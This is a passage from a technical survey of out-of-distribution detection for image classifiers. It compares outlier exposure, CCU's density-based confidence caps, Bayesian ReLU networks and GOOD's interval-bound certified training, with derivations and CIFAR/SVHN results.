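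The equivalences hold for ideal networks with unlimited data, and they don't make the scores identical. Bitterwolf and colleagues give an example in which OE fails even in the ideal case. A classifier has to name the country that issued a one-euro coin, and half the photographs show the side that is the same in every country. The correct prediction for those photographs is uniform across countries. If the training outliers are poker chips, the correct prediction for them is also uniform, so OE cannot tell these coins from the chips, although a discriminator easily could. Real datasets have milder versions of the problem. An ambiguous CIFAR-100 photograph may get low confidence even though it is plainly in-distribution, which may partly explain why OE gains so little when CIFAR-100 is the in-distribution and CIFAR-10 is the test out-distribution.

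The discriminator alone does poorly on the near pair, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution and outliers from OpenImages, a large collection of photographs, the discriminator in the shared network had an AUC of only 68.3% against CIFAR-100, compared with 89.6% for an ordinary classifier. The discriminator had learned to separate CIFAR-10 from OpenImages, and CIFAR-100 images apparently look much more like CIFAR-10. Combining it with the classifier in the same network raised the AUC to 89.8%. ProoD uses the same two parts and adds a certificate to the discriminator.

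### The choice of outliers

80 Million Tiny Images was the standard source of outliers for years, although it overlaps with both CIFAR sets. Without filtering, the same photograph of a dog could appear in training both with the label "dog" and as an outlier that should get a uniform prediction, and a CIFAR-10 detector could be trained on CIFAR-100 test images. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the known copies of images in either CIFAR set, but other pictures of the same classes, such as dogs, remained.

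The collection's creators later withdrew it after Birhane and Prabhu exposed offensive and prejudicial images in it, according to Bitterwolf and colleagues. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich offer a cleaned subset of 300,000 images as an alternative in *outlier exposure*, the code repository for their paper. Its stricter filter excludes all images that belong to CIFAR classes or to the classes of two scene collections used as test sets, along with images that have "divisive metadata".

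Bitterwolf and colleagues switched to OpenImages and shrank its roughly nine million training photographs to CIFAR size. They also evaluated the published OE networks trained on 80 Million Tiny Images, so the two sources can be compared by AUC.

| Pair | Ordinary network | OE, 80 Million Tiny Images | Ordinary network, stronger augmentation | OE, OpenImages, stronger augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
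| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 87.8% | 94.8% | 89.6% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 91.9% | 99.5% | 93.5% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 75.3% | 79.5% | 76.1% | 76.0% |
| CIFAR-100 against SVHN | 71.4% | 94.1% | 82.3% | 89.5% |

The networks for the OpenImages comparison also trained with more varied random image distortions (augmentation), which seems to have helped the ordinary network, so it is fairest to compare OE's gains over the ordinary network within each half of the table. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, OE gained 7.0 points with the old outliers and 0.4 with the new ones. Against SVHN, OE kept most of its gain with the new outliers. The augmentation could explain some of the drop against CIFAR-100, but probably not all of it.

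Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute the better results with 80 Million Tiny Images to the fact that CIFAR was drawn from it. This could help in two ways. Outliers from the same source share CIFAR's framing and picture quality, so the network has to separate them by content, as it must in the near pair. The collection probably also contains many images of wolves and leopards that were not included in CIFAR-100. In that case, the classes of CIFAR-100 were not new to the detector, even though the test images were. The early results may therefore overstate how well the detector handles new classes, and removing duplicates does not correct for this.

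With different training outliers, AUCs of 90% and 95% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 may both be fair results for OE, so the choice of outliers matters for any comparison with certified methods.

### OE among detectors without outliers

OE is still a standard baseline. *GEODE* (2026), which proposes a new training method, retrained OE with the OpenOOD code as one of its comparisons. *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists OE beside seven detectors that use no outliers. The scores are average AUCs over OpenOOD's near and far sets.

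| | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of an ordinary network | 88.0% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 77.8% |
| Best of the seven without outliers | 92.8% | 97.0% | 81.5% | 82.7% |
| OE | 94.8% | 96.0% | 88.3% | 81.4% |
| AOE | 95.6% | 97.0% | 88.3% | 86.0% |

OE is ahead on the near sets and slightly behind on the far ones. In three of the four columns, the best detector without outliers is T2FNorm, which normalises the network's internal features during training. The comparison could also include stronger methods than some of these seven. *RankOOD* (2025) lists a far average of 85.7% on CIFAR-100 for G-ODIN, which also trains without outliers.

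OE's lead on the near sets of CIFAR-100 comes largely from Tiny ImageNet, which closely resembles its training outliers. *RankOOD* reports the two sets separately, and OE reaches 99.9% on Tiny ImageNet but 76.7% on CIFAR-10, where an ordinary network's confidence reaches 78.5%. So in these results OE makes detection slightly worse on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, one of the pairs that matter here. OE's averages in the two papers match down to the standard deviation, so both papers probably took them from OpenOOD's published results, and the averages should count as one measurement.

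Picking the best detector in each column also favours the methods without outliers, because nobody knows in advance which one will perform best. Yang and colleagues compared sixteen detectors for already trained networks and found that none was reliable everywhere. On CIFAR-100, for example, a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance (a distance to the class averages that accounts for the data's spread) had a mean AUC of 66.3% with one network architecture and 77.5% with another.

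AOE, the last row of the table, is Wan and colleagues' own method. They argue that uniform targets are too blunt because they discard useful information, such as the fact that a school bus looks more like a truck than like a cat. AOE replaces the uniform target with a softened version of the network's own prediction. On CIFAR-100, the improvement is large on the far sets (4.6 points) but negligible on the near sets. The comparison comes from the team that designed AOE.

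### No bound in any region

The OE loss is an average over the outliers drawn during training. If a ten-class network gave 99.1% confidence to one outlier in a thousand and uniform predictions to the rest, the outlier term would exceed its minimum by only 0.004, and training could end without anyone noticing. AUC is also an average, so a good AUC is compatible with high confidence on some images. For an image outside the training sample, even one that differs from a training outlier by a single brightness level, OE provides no upper limit on the confidence except the trivial 100%. The formula for the ideal network doesn't provide one either, because a real network only approximates it, and nobody can say how large the error is at a given image. The approximation failed on the altered chimpanzee photograph, for example.

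An OE network with ReLU units is provably overconfident far from the data, because the overconfidence theorem applies to ReLU networks whatever weights the training produces. Adding distant points to the outliers would only push the overconfident region farther out. Removing it requires a different architecture, such as the one CCU uses. CCU also certifies regions around noise images in which attacks make OE overconfident.

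## Certified Certain Uncertainty: density models that cap confidence

An ideal OE network blends class probabilities with a uniform distribution, weighting them by the probability that the image is in-distribution. A real network only approximates this blend, but in CCU, Meinke and Hein compute it explicitly. An ordinary network supplies the class probabilities, and two density models set their weight. The density models' formulas are simple enough to bound over a whole region, which provably limits the confidence there, whatever the network outputs.

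### Blending the network with a uniform guess

Let $s_k(x)$ be the softmax probabilities of an ordinary network with $K$ classes. Let $p(x\mid\text{in})$ and $p(x\mid\text{out})$ be estimates of how densely in-distribution images and outliers lie around $x$, and let $\lambda$ be the assumed number of outliers per in-distribution image. CCU outputs

$$p_k(x) = w(x)\,s_k(x) + \big(1-w(x)\big)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x\mid\text{in})}{p(x\mid\text{in}) + \lambda\,p(x\mid\text{out})}.$$

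By Bayes' rule, $w(x)$ is the estimated probability that $x$ is in-distribution. Meinke and Hein set $\lambda = 1$ in all their experiments, although they note that in principle it should reflect how harmful an overconfident prediction would be.

No softmax probability exceeds 1, so the confidence is at most $w + (1-w)/K$. In terms of the density ratio $r(x) = p(x\mid\text{in})/p(x\mid\text{out})$, this cap is

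$$\max_k p_k(x) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{1 + K\,r(x)/\lambda}{1 + r(x)/\lambda}.$$

The network does not appear on the right-hand side. When the ratio is close to zero, the cap is close to $1/K$, even if the network gives one class all of its probability.

The blend never changes the predicted class. The uniform part adds the same amount to every class, so $p_k(x) - p_l(x) = w(x)\,(s_k(x) - s_l(x))$. Because the weight $w$ is always positive, the network's top-ranked class stays first. A poorly fitted density model can still make CCU too unsure about an in-distribution image. Accuracy can also change because the network trains on a different loss. In Meinke and Hein's tests, CCU had a test error of 5.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 5.6% for an ordinary network, and 25.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 23.3%.

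### The two density models

Each density is a Gaussian mixture, a sum of 100 bell-shaped bumps:

$$p(x\mid\text{in}) = \sum_{i=1}^{100} a_i\, e^{-d(x,\mu_i)^2/2\sigma_i^2}, \qquad p(x\mid\text{out}) = \sum_{j=1}^{100} c_j\, e^{-d(x,\nu_j)^2/2\theta_j^2}.$$

The centroids $\mu_i$ and $\nu_j$ are the points in image space where the bumps are centred, and $\sigma_i$ and $\theta_j$ are the widths of the bumps. The widths determine the heights $a_i$ and $c_j$, because each bump holds a hundredth of the total probability.

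A hundred Gaussians describe photographs only crudely. Meinke and Hein acknowledge that other generative models, such as variational autoencoders and normalizing flows, are more powerful. But those models sometimes assign high density to inputs far from their training data, and there is no direct way to control this. A Gaussian's density, by contrast, falls off at a known rate in every direction.

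The function $d$ is a Mahalanobis distance, $d(x,y) = \lVert C^{-1/2}(x-y)\rVert_2$, where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the in-distribution training images. It measures each step relative to how much the training images vary in that direction. If their standard deviation is 2 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a step of 0.2 has length 0.1 in the first and 2 in the second. Some directions have almost no variance, so Meinke and Hein raise every variance below a millionth of the largest to that level. Even so, a step in one direction can count up to a thousand times as much as an equal step in another.

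The bumps of the out-distribution must also be wider than those of the in-distribution, so that the out-density dominates far from the data. The initial fit satisfies this condition, but training could break it. After every training step, Meinke and Hein therefore raise any $\theta_j$ below twice the largest $\sigma_i$ to that threshold.

### The cap in one dimension and in many

In an example with ten classes and $\lambda = 1$, each density is a single Gaussian centred at 0, with standard deviation 1 for the in-distribution and 2 for the out-distribution. The density ratio is then $r(x) = 2e^{-3x^2/8}$. At $x = 0$ the ratio is 2, the weight $w$ is 2/3, and the cap on confidence is 2/3 + 1/30, or 0.70. At $x = 2$ the cap is 0.38. At $x = 4$ the ratio is only 0.005, and the cap is about 0.104, barely above the minimum of 0.1. If the standard deviations were swapped, the ratio would grow with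 distance, and the cap at $x = 4$ would be 0.996, too high to limit confidence usefully.

A classifier that can never be more than 70% confident would be poor, but this problem disappears in high dimensions. With the same two widths in $D$ dimensions, the ratio is $2^D e^{-3\lVert x\rVert^2/8}$. Most points drawn from the narrow Gaussian lie about $\sqrt{D}$ from the centre, and most points from the wide one lie about $2\sqrt{D}$ from it.

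| Dimensions | Cap at distance $\sqrt{D}$ | Cap at distance $2\sqrt{D}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 38% |
| 10 | 96.4% | 10.03% |
| 3,072 | 100% (rounded) | 10% (rounded) |

Each dimension multiplies the ratio by a factor that is above 1 for typical in-distribution points and below 1 for typical outliers. For a CIFAR image, which has 3,072 dimensions, the ratio is about $10^{424}$ at the shorter distance and $10^{-1076}$ at the longer one.

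The cap then drops abruptly with distance, from 99.8% at 75.25 to 10.4% at 75.45 in the 3,072-dimensional example. A real photograph beyond the drop gets a nearly uniform prediction, which may be why CCU gave confidence below 11% to 529 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. On SVHN, where the images are more alike, it did so for only 20 of 26,032.

### Training, with OE as a special case

Meinke and Hein train the network and the density models together by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed images and labels most probable. The log-probability of an image with its label is $\log p_y(x) + \log p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the density of the whole mixture of in-distribution images and outliers. An outlier has no label, so its class term is an average over all classes. Training minimises

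$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(z)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\log p(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[-\log p(z)\big].$$

Replacing the blended probabilities $p_k$ with the network's own $s_k$ and dropping the two density terms leaves exactly the OE loss.

In CCU, the first two terms train both the network and the density models. If the network is confident about an outlier, training can lower either the network's confidence or the weight $w$ at that image. Where $w$ is already close to zero, the outlier's class term is near its minimum, so training barely corrects the network. The network inside CCU can therefore remain overconfident there, although this doesn't show in the blended output.

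Meinke and Hein used 80 Million Tiny Images as outliers, in batches of 128 alongside 128 in-distribution images. They also considered a uniform density over all valid images, which requires no assumptions about the outliers, but preferred a density fitted to real pictures. They initialised the in-distribution mixture with expectation-maximization, a standard fitting procedure, and used a sample of 20,000 outliers to initialise the other mixture. Because the density terms differ greatly in magnitude from the class terms, they used a learning rate of 0.00001 for the mixtures, compared with 0.1 for the network on CIFAR and SVHN.

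### Uniform confidence far from the training data

For any $\epsilon > 0$, Theorem 3.1 in Meinke and Hein's paper guarantees that every class probability is at most $(1+\epsilon)/K$ once an input $z$ is far enough from its nearest training image. The theorem requires every component of the out-distribution density to be wider than every component of the in-distribution density. As the distance grows, every class probability tends to $1/K$.

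The first step of the proof simplifies the cap. The function $(1+Kt)/(1+t)$ bends downwards, so it lies below its tangent at $t = 0$, and the confidence is at most

$$\frac{1}{K}\Big(1 + (K-1)\frac{r(z)}{\lambda}\Big).$$

It remains to show that $(K-1)\,r(z)/\lambda$ falls below $\epsilon$. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the centre and width of the in-distribution bump that is nearest to $z$ when each distance is divided by the bump's width. The in-density is at most $A\,e^{-d(z,\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}$, where $A$ is the sum of all in-distribution heights. The out-density is at least as large as any single one of its bumps, say one with centre $\nu$, width $\theta$ and height $c$. By the triangle inequality, $z$ is no farther from $\nu$ than $d(z,\mu) + d(\mu,\nu)$. Writing $t$ for $d(z,\mu)$,

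$$r(z) \;\leq\; \frac{A}{c}\,\exp\Big(-\frac{t^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{(t + d(\mu,\nu))^2}{2\theta^2}\Big).$$

Since $\theta$ is larger than $\sigma$, the negative square wins for large $t$ and the ratio goes to zero. Solving the quadratic inequality gives an explicit distance. With $\Delta = \theta^2/\sigma^2 - 1$ and $x_*$ for the nearest training image, it is enough that

$$d(z,x_*) \;\geq\; d(x_*,\mu) + d(\mu,\nu)\Big(\frac{2}{\Delta} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\Delta}}\Big) + \theta\sqrt{\frac{2}{\Delta}\log\frac{(K-1)A}{\epsilon\lambda c}}.$$

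The printed theorem omits a factor of 2 under the last root, although the steps of its proof lead to it. The one-dimensional example shows that the factor is necessary. With a training image at 0 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the printed formula gives a distance of 2.63, where the cap is still 21.7% instead of the stated 11%. The corrected distance is 3.72, where the cap is 10.99%. The error affects only the explicit distance, by a factor of at most $\sqrt{2}$, so the limit of $1/K$ still holds.

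CCU's theorem is consistent with the overconfidence theorem for ReLU networks because the complete classifier is not a ReLU network. The network inside it still becomes extremely confident along almost every ray, but its softmax probabilities cannot exceed 1 and its weight in the blend shrinks to zero, so its contribution to the blend also shrinks to zero.

### A cap over a whole ball

Corollary 3.1 bounds the confidence for every input within a distance $R$ of a chosen image $x_0$:

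$$\max_{d(x,x_0)\leq R} p_k(x) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{1 + K\,b/\lambda}{1 + b/\lambda}, \qquad b = \frac{\sum_i a_i \exp\big(-\max\{d(x_0,\mu_i)-R,\,0\}^2/2\sigma_i^2\big)}{\sum_j c_j \exp\big(-(d(x_0,\nu_j)+R)^2/2\theta_j^2\big)}.$$

Here $b$ is an upper bound on the density ratio anywhere in the ball. Compared with $x_0$, an input in the ball can be at most $R$ closer to an in-distribution centre and at most $R$ farther from an out-distribution centre. The formula therefore gives every in-distribution bump its highest possible value and every out-distribution bump its lowest. The cap is the same as before, with $b$ in place of the ratio. The calculation needs only the distances from $x_0$ to the 200 centres.

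For ten classes, $b/\lambda = 0.01$ caps confidence at (1 + 0.1)/(10 × 1.01), or 10.9%. The cap rises to 18.2% at $b/\lambda = 0.1$ and 55% at $b/\lambda = 1$.

The bound is loose because usually no single input in the region is both as close as possible to every in-distribution centre and as far as possible from every out-distribution centre. In the one-dimensional example, both centres are at 0. For the interval from 3.5 to 4.5, the formula evaluates the in-density at 3.5 and the out-density at 4.5, which gives a cap of 14.7%. The pointwise cap is highest at 3.5, where it is 11.8%.

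Because $b$ grows with $R$, a simple search finds the largest ball on which the cap stays below a chosen level. Keeping the cap on ten-class confidence at or below 11%, 1.1 times the uniform value, requires $b/\lambda$ to be at most 0.1/8.9, or about 0.011. If $b/\lambda$ already exceeds this limit at $R = 0$, no ball qualifies.

### The noise experiment

Meinke and Hein tested other detectors inside these balls. For each in-distribution dataset, they generated 200 uniform noise images and found the largest ball around each where CCU's confidence provably stays at or below 1.1 times uniform confidence. They then searched each ball for the valid image that maximized a detector's confidence, using projected gradient descent with 500 steps and 50 random restarts. An image counted as fooling the detector if the detector's confidence on it was above its median confidence on in-distribution test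 images.

| | CIFAR-10: fooled | CIFAR-10: AUC | SVHN: fooled | SVHN: AUC | CIFAR-100: fooled | CIFAR-100: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.1% |
| OE | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 2.5% |
| ACET | 0% | 99.9% | 3.0% | 96.5% | 3.5% | 95.8% |
| CCU | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

On unaltered uniform noise, OE had an AUC of 98.8% with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution and 100.0% with SVHN. The attack reduced both AUCs to zero. ACET, which trains on attacked outliers, performed nearly as well as CCU but has no certificate.

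CCU's AUC of 100% is also an empirical result of the attack, and the certificate alone guarantees less. If the confidence reached 11% in every ball, the noise would score higher than the 5.3% of CIFAR-10 test images with confidence below 11%, so the guaranteed AUC is 94.7%. It is 99.9% for SVHN and 98.7% for CIFAR-100. Meinke and Hein write that these guaranteed values exceed every other detector's AUC under attack on both CIFAR sets, but in their own results ACET's AUC under attack is 99.9% on CIFAR-10.

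The choice of balls favours CCU, since the experiment covers only regions where CCU already has a proven guarantee. The balls are also large, and some of the altered images look quite unlike the original noise. A ball containing real photographs of dogs would be a bad test, because a detector should be confident about those. Meinke and Hein checked and found no training or test images in any of the balls.

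A second version of ACET shows how much the shape of the ball matters. The version in the table was trained on attacked pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, while the second was trained on uniform noise attacked within an $l_\infty$ ball of radius 0.3. Although the test attack also started from noise, it fooled the second version on 64.5% of the noise images for CIFAR-10 and 95.5% for SVHN. Meinke and Hein's explanation is that CCU's balls and the $l_\infty$ balls overlap little, so training on one kind did not protect the network inside the other.

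### Why the certificate is empty around photographs

The mismatch between the two kinds of ball also weakens CCU's guarantee. Bitterwolf and colleagues retrained CCU with their own network architecture and evaluated its certificate for $l_\infty$ balls. The guaranteed AUC was 0.0% on every test set, for classifiers trained on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. Even around uniform noise, the certified upper bounds on confidence were higher than the confidence of any in-distribution test image. Attacks on that noise failed completely, leaving an adversarial AUC of 100%, so CCU was robust there but the certificate could not prove it, whereas attacks on natural images did succeed.

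A ball under CCU's distance is an ellipsoid in ordinary image space, long in the directions where training images vary and up to a thousand times shorter in those where they hardly vary. An $l_\infty$ ball is a cube. To certify the cube, Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for an ellipsoid that was sure to contain it and applied the corollary to that ellipsoid.

The ellipsoid has to be huge to contain the cube. For CIFAR images and a radius of 0.01, the cube's corners are $0.01\sqrt{3072}$, or about 0.554, from its centre in Euclidean distance. Suppose the training images have a standard deviation of 5 in their most variable direction. The smallest standard deviation that CCU allows is then 0.005, and a corner in a direction with that standard deviation would be 0.554/0.005, or about 111 units, from the centre in CCU's distance. The training images are only about $\sqrt{3072}$, or 55 units,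 from their mean. An ellipsoid with a radius of 111 around a typical picture would therefore contain much of the training set, and no useful classifier can have low confidence on all those images.

This conversion is pessimistic, since no corner of the cube has to point exactly in the narrowest direction. A tighter calculation might certify something around noise. Bitterwolf and colleagues stress that the failure there comes from the incompatible definitions of a ball, and do not present it as a flaw in CCU's proof.

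For photographs, changing the shape of the ball would not be enough, because the corollary requires a small density ratio at the starting image. A chimpanzee photograph shares fur, outdoor backgrounds and similar colours with the mammal images in CIFAR-10, and a hundred Gaussians fitted to pixel values can hardly separate them. If the density ratio at the chimpanzee photograph is 1, the cap at that single point is already 55%, and any ball around it has a higher cap. In such cases CCU depends on its network, which is trained on outliers much as an OE network is. This is consistent with CCU's AUC on unaltered natural images, which is close to OE's.

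### Bayesian networks far from the data

Another approach to distant inputs replaces the ReLU network's fixed weights with a probability distribution. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) studied networks with a Gaussian distribution over the weights. Such a network predicts by averaging the class probabilities over many possible weight settings, and the average is less confident where these settings disagree.

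For two classes, let $f(x)$ be the difference between the logits at the mean weights and $v(x)$ the variance of this difference. A standard approximation gives the confidence as

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-|z(x)|}}, \qquad z(x) = \frac{f(x)}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v(x)/8}}.$$

The decision boundary doesn't move, because $z$ is zero exactly where $f$ is zero. Along a ray $\alpha x$, the logit difference grows in proportion to $\alpha$ and the variance in proportion to $\alpha^2$. The numerator and denominator of $z$ therefore grow at the same rate, so the confidence approaches a limit below 1. For example, suppose $f(x) = 2x$ and the weight 2 has a standard deviation of 2. Far from the data, the confidence levels off at 83%. With a fixed weight, it would approach 100%. A larger variance lowers this limit but also lowers the confidence near the training data.

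A Gaussian over the last layer's weights is enough for the result. Users can add it to a trained network with a Laplace approximation, which centres the Gaussian on the trained weights and derives its spread from the curvature of the loss. Kristiadi and colleagues also applied Laplace approximations to OE and ACET networks, and report high uncertainty far from the training data and strong detection on ordinary test sets.

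The proof covers only two classes. The experiments on networks with more classes used uniform noise multiplied by 2,000, which lies far outside the range of valid images. For CIFAR-10, the last-layer method reduced mean confidence on this noise from 98.7% to 17.4% and raised the AUC from 10.9% to 100.0%. For SVHN, mean confidence fell from 98.7% to 27.5%. But for MNIST, the same method left mean confidence at 99.9%, with an AUC of 9.6%. The two-class result therefore does not reliably extend to networks with more classes.

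*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) lowers the limit to $1/K$ for any number of classes. The method adds a zero-mean random function to each logit. The function's variance is negligible near the training data and grows with the cube of the distance, as if the network had infinitely many extra ReLU units spread over the input space. The denominator of $z$ now grows like $\alpha^{3/2}$, faster than the numerator, so $z$ shrinks to zero. Adding a variance of $|x|^3$ to the two-class example lowers the confidence to 57.8% at $x = 100$ and 50.8% at $x = 10{,}000$.

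The extension needs no retraining. A version that also uses the network's internal features helps on ordinary images. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset, and after tuning on synthetic noise images, it lowered the mean FPR95 over five test sets from 29.8% to 24.2%. Kristiadi and colleagues say their work complements CCU, which reaches uniform confidence far from the training data without a Bayesian neural network.

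The Bayesian theorem treats the network as linear in its weights and approximates the average softmax output. In practice, the network's predictions are averages over random samples of the weights, so the theorem does not strictly describe them. CCU's theorem applies to the classifier's actual formula and gives a distance at which the bound takes effect. The Bayesian results apply only along a ray from the origin and do not cap confidence in a ball around a particular image.

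## GOOD: bounding confidence around each outlier with intervals

CCU fails to certify photographs because its cap on confidence depends on density models that barely distinguish a chimpanzee from a dog. GOOD uses no density models. Bitterwolf and colleagues compute an upper bound on the network's own confidence over the whole $l_\infty$ ball around an outlier, and train the network to make that bound small.

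### Pushing intervals through a network

The calculation is interval bound propagation (IBP), which *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) describes as a simple application of interval arithmetic to neural networks. It starts with an interval for each pixel value, from $x_j - \varepsilon$ to $x_j + \varepsilon$, cut off at 0 and 1 so that only valid images count. It then computes an interval for each unit in the first layer, uses those to compute intervals for the second layer, and so on.

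Suppose a layer receives inputs $y_j$ that lie between $\underline{y}_j$ and $\overline{y}_j$. The output of unit $i$, with weights $W_{ij}$ and constant $b_i$, then lies between

$$\underline{z}_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_j \big[\max(W_{ij},0)\,\underline{y}_j + \min(W_{ij},0)\,\overline{y}_j\big] + b_i\Big)$$

and

$$\overline{z}_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_j \big[\max(W_{ij},0)\,\overline{y}_j + \min(W_{ij},0)\,\underline{y}_j\big] + b_i\Big).$$

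The upper limit uses each input's highest value where the weight is positive and its lowest where the weight is negative. The lower limit does the opposite. The ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so it can be applied directly to the limits.

Take a network with two inputs at (0.5, 0.2) and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, so that $x_1$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.3. The hidden units are $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 0.5)$, and the difference between the logits of two classes is $h_1 - h_2$. IBP gives these intervals:

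| | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 |
| $h_2$ | 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 | 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| $h_1 - h_2$ | 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 |

The upper bound on the logit difference is 0.5, but no input reaches it. Neither unit receives a negative number in this region, so the ReLUs change nothing and the difference is exactly $(x_1 - x_2) - (x_1 + x_2 - 0.5) = 0.5 - 2x_2$. Its true maximum is 0.3, at $x_2 = 0.1$. IBP therefore proves that confidence is at most 62.2%, while the true maximum is 57.4%.

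### Why the bound is loose

Each hidden unit in the example has the correct interval. The error arises when IBP combines the intervals, because it treats them as independent even though both units depend on the same inputs. Reaching 0.5 would require $x_1 = 0.6$ in the first unit and $x_1 = 0.4$ in the second. The true difference doesn't depend on $x_1$.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) measures this looseness by dividing the width of the exact interval by the width of the IBP interval, which is computed layer by layer. The ratio is 1 when IBP is exact and approaches 0 as its bounds get looser. In the example, the exact interval runs from −0.1 to 0.3 and the IBP interval from −0.3 to 0.5, so the ratio is 0.5.

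The error grows with depth because IBP passes only intervals from one layer to the next, so it loses the dependencies between values at every layer. For example, a layer can rotate a pair of values by 45 degrees, turning $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(x_1 - x_2,\; x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{2}$, with added constants large enough to keep all the ReLUs on. Eight such layers make a full turn, so every point ends where it began, apart from a constant shift, and the exact intervals are as wide as at the start. IBP multiplies the width by $\sqrt{2}$ at each layer, so its intervals are 16 times as wide after eight layers and 1,024 times as wide after twenty.

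A unit that stays off has the opposite effect. If its upper limit before the ReLU is negative, it outputs zero for every image in the ball, so its interval shrinks to a single point. Training can therefore tighten the bounds by switching units off around outliers. This seems to happen in practice. For GOOD networks trained on MNIST digits, most test outliers lie where the output is completely flat.

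Tighter methods exist, but they require a lot of computation. IBP takes little more computation than running the network on an image, since each layer's limits follow from those of the layer before. According to *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, methods that track linear bounds need computation equivalent to many network evaluations, and that number grows in proportion to the number of inputs. A CIFAR image has 3,072 inputs. This difference matters because GOOD has to recompute the bound for every outlier at every training step. Earlier work also found that IBP bounds become very tight in networks trained to make them small.

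### From logit differences to confidence

Softmax probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so Bitterwolf and colleagues bound those differences directly. Let $\overline{z}_j$ and $\underline{z}_j$ be the limits for the last hidden layer, and let $w_{kj}$ and $b_k$ be the weights and constant that produce the logit of class $k$. For every pair of classes,

$$f_k - f_l \;\leq\; D_{kl} = \sum_j \big[\max(w_{kj}-w_{lj},0)\,\overline{z}_j + \min(w_{kj}-w_{lj},0)\,\underline{z}_j\big] + b_k - b_l.$$

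Subtracting the weights first removes some of the looseness. For example, if two logits both equal $5z$ for a hidden unit $z$ between 0 and 1, bounding them separately allows a difference of up to 5, but $D_{kl}$ gives the correct value of 0.

The probability of class $k$ is 1 divided by the sum of $e^{-(f_k - f_l)}$ over all classes $l$. Putting the largest possible difference into every term gives the smallest possible sum, and therefore a cap on the confidence anywhere in the ball:

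$$\max_{x' \in B(x)} \mathrm{Conf}(x') \;\leq\; \max_k \frac{1}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{-D_{kl}}}.$$

With ten classes, the cap is 15.5% if every $D_{kl}$ between different classes equals 0.5, 23.2% if they all equal 1, and 94.3% if they all equal 5. Nine equal differences of about 0.97 would give the chimpanzee's certificate of 22.7%.

### Training on the bound

The GAUCs for GOOD come from this cap, but Bitterwolf and colleagues could not minimise it directly because the $D_{kl}$ are huge at the start of training, and the cap is so close to 100% that it hardly changes with the weights. If all nine differences are 20, the logarithm of the cap has a slope of about 0.00000002 with respect to them, which gives almost no gradient for training.

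They therefore replaced the sum with $K$ times its smallest term, which gives a looser bound:

$$\log \mathrm{Conf} \;\leq\; D - \log K, \qquad D = \max_{k,l} D_{kl}.$$

This looser cap is useless as a certificate when $D$ is large, since at $D = 20$ it allows a "confidence" of nearly 50 million. But its slope with respect to $D$ is always 1, and like the tighter cap, it is lowest when all logits are equal throughout the ball.

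Now the problem is size, because $D$ can exceed the classification loss by several orders of magnitude. GOOD's loss for an outlier $z$ is

$$L(z;\varepsilon) = \log\Big(\frac{D^2}{2} + 1\Big).$$

At $D = 1000$ the loss is only 13.1 and its slope is 0.002, so a single outlier with an enormous bound cannot dominate a training step. For small $D$ the loss is close to $D^2/2$, which penalises the larger of the remaining bounds more heavily and pushes them all towards similar low values. A reviewer thought combining the logarithm and the square looked ad hoc. The researchers answered that leaving out one or both had made training less stable.

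The complete objective adds this loss to the usual cross-entropy on in-distribution images, with a weight $\kappa$ that corresponds to OE's $\lambda$. Even with the logarithm, adding the new term all at once made the networks trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN give uniform predictions for every image, including in-distribution ones, and they never recovered.

Bitterwolf and colleagues avoided this by starting from a network already trained with CEDA, a close relative of OE, and raising $\varepsilon$ and $\kappa$ gradually. At $\varepsilon = 0$ every interval is a single point, so IBP is exact and the loss only penalizes unequal logits on the outlier itself. In the two-input example, the IBP bound is $0.1 + 4\varepsilon$ and the true maximum is $0.1 + 2\varepsilon$, so at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ they are 0.02 apart. A slow increase lets the weights adapt while the bounds are still informative. For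 CIFAR-10, $\varepsilon$ reached its final value of 0.01 at epoch 204 and $\kappa$ reached 1 at epoch 298, out of 900 epochs.

### Outliers that look like CIFAR-10 classes

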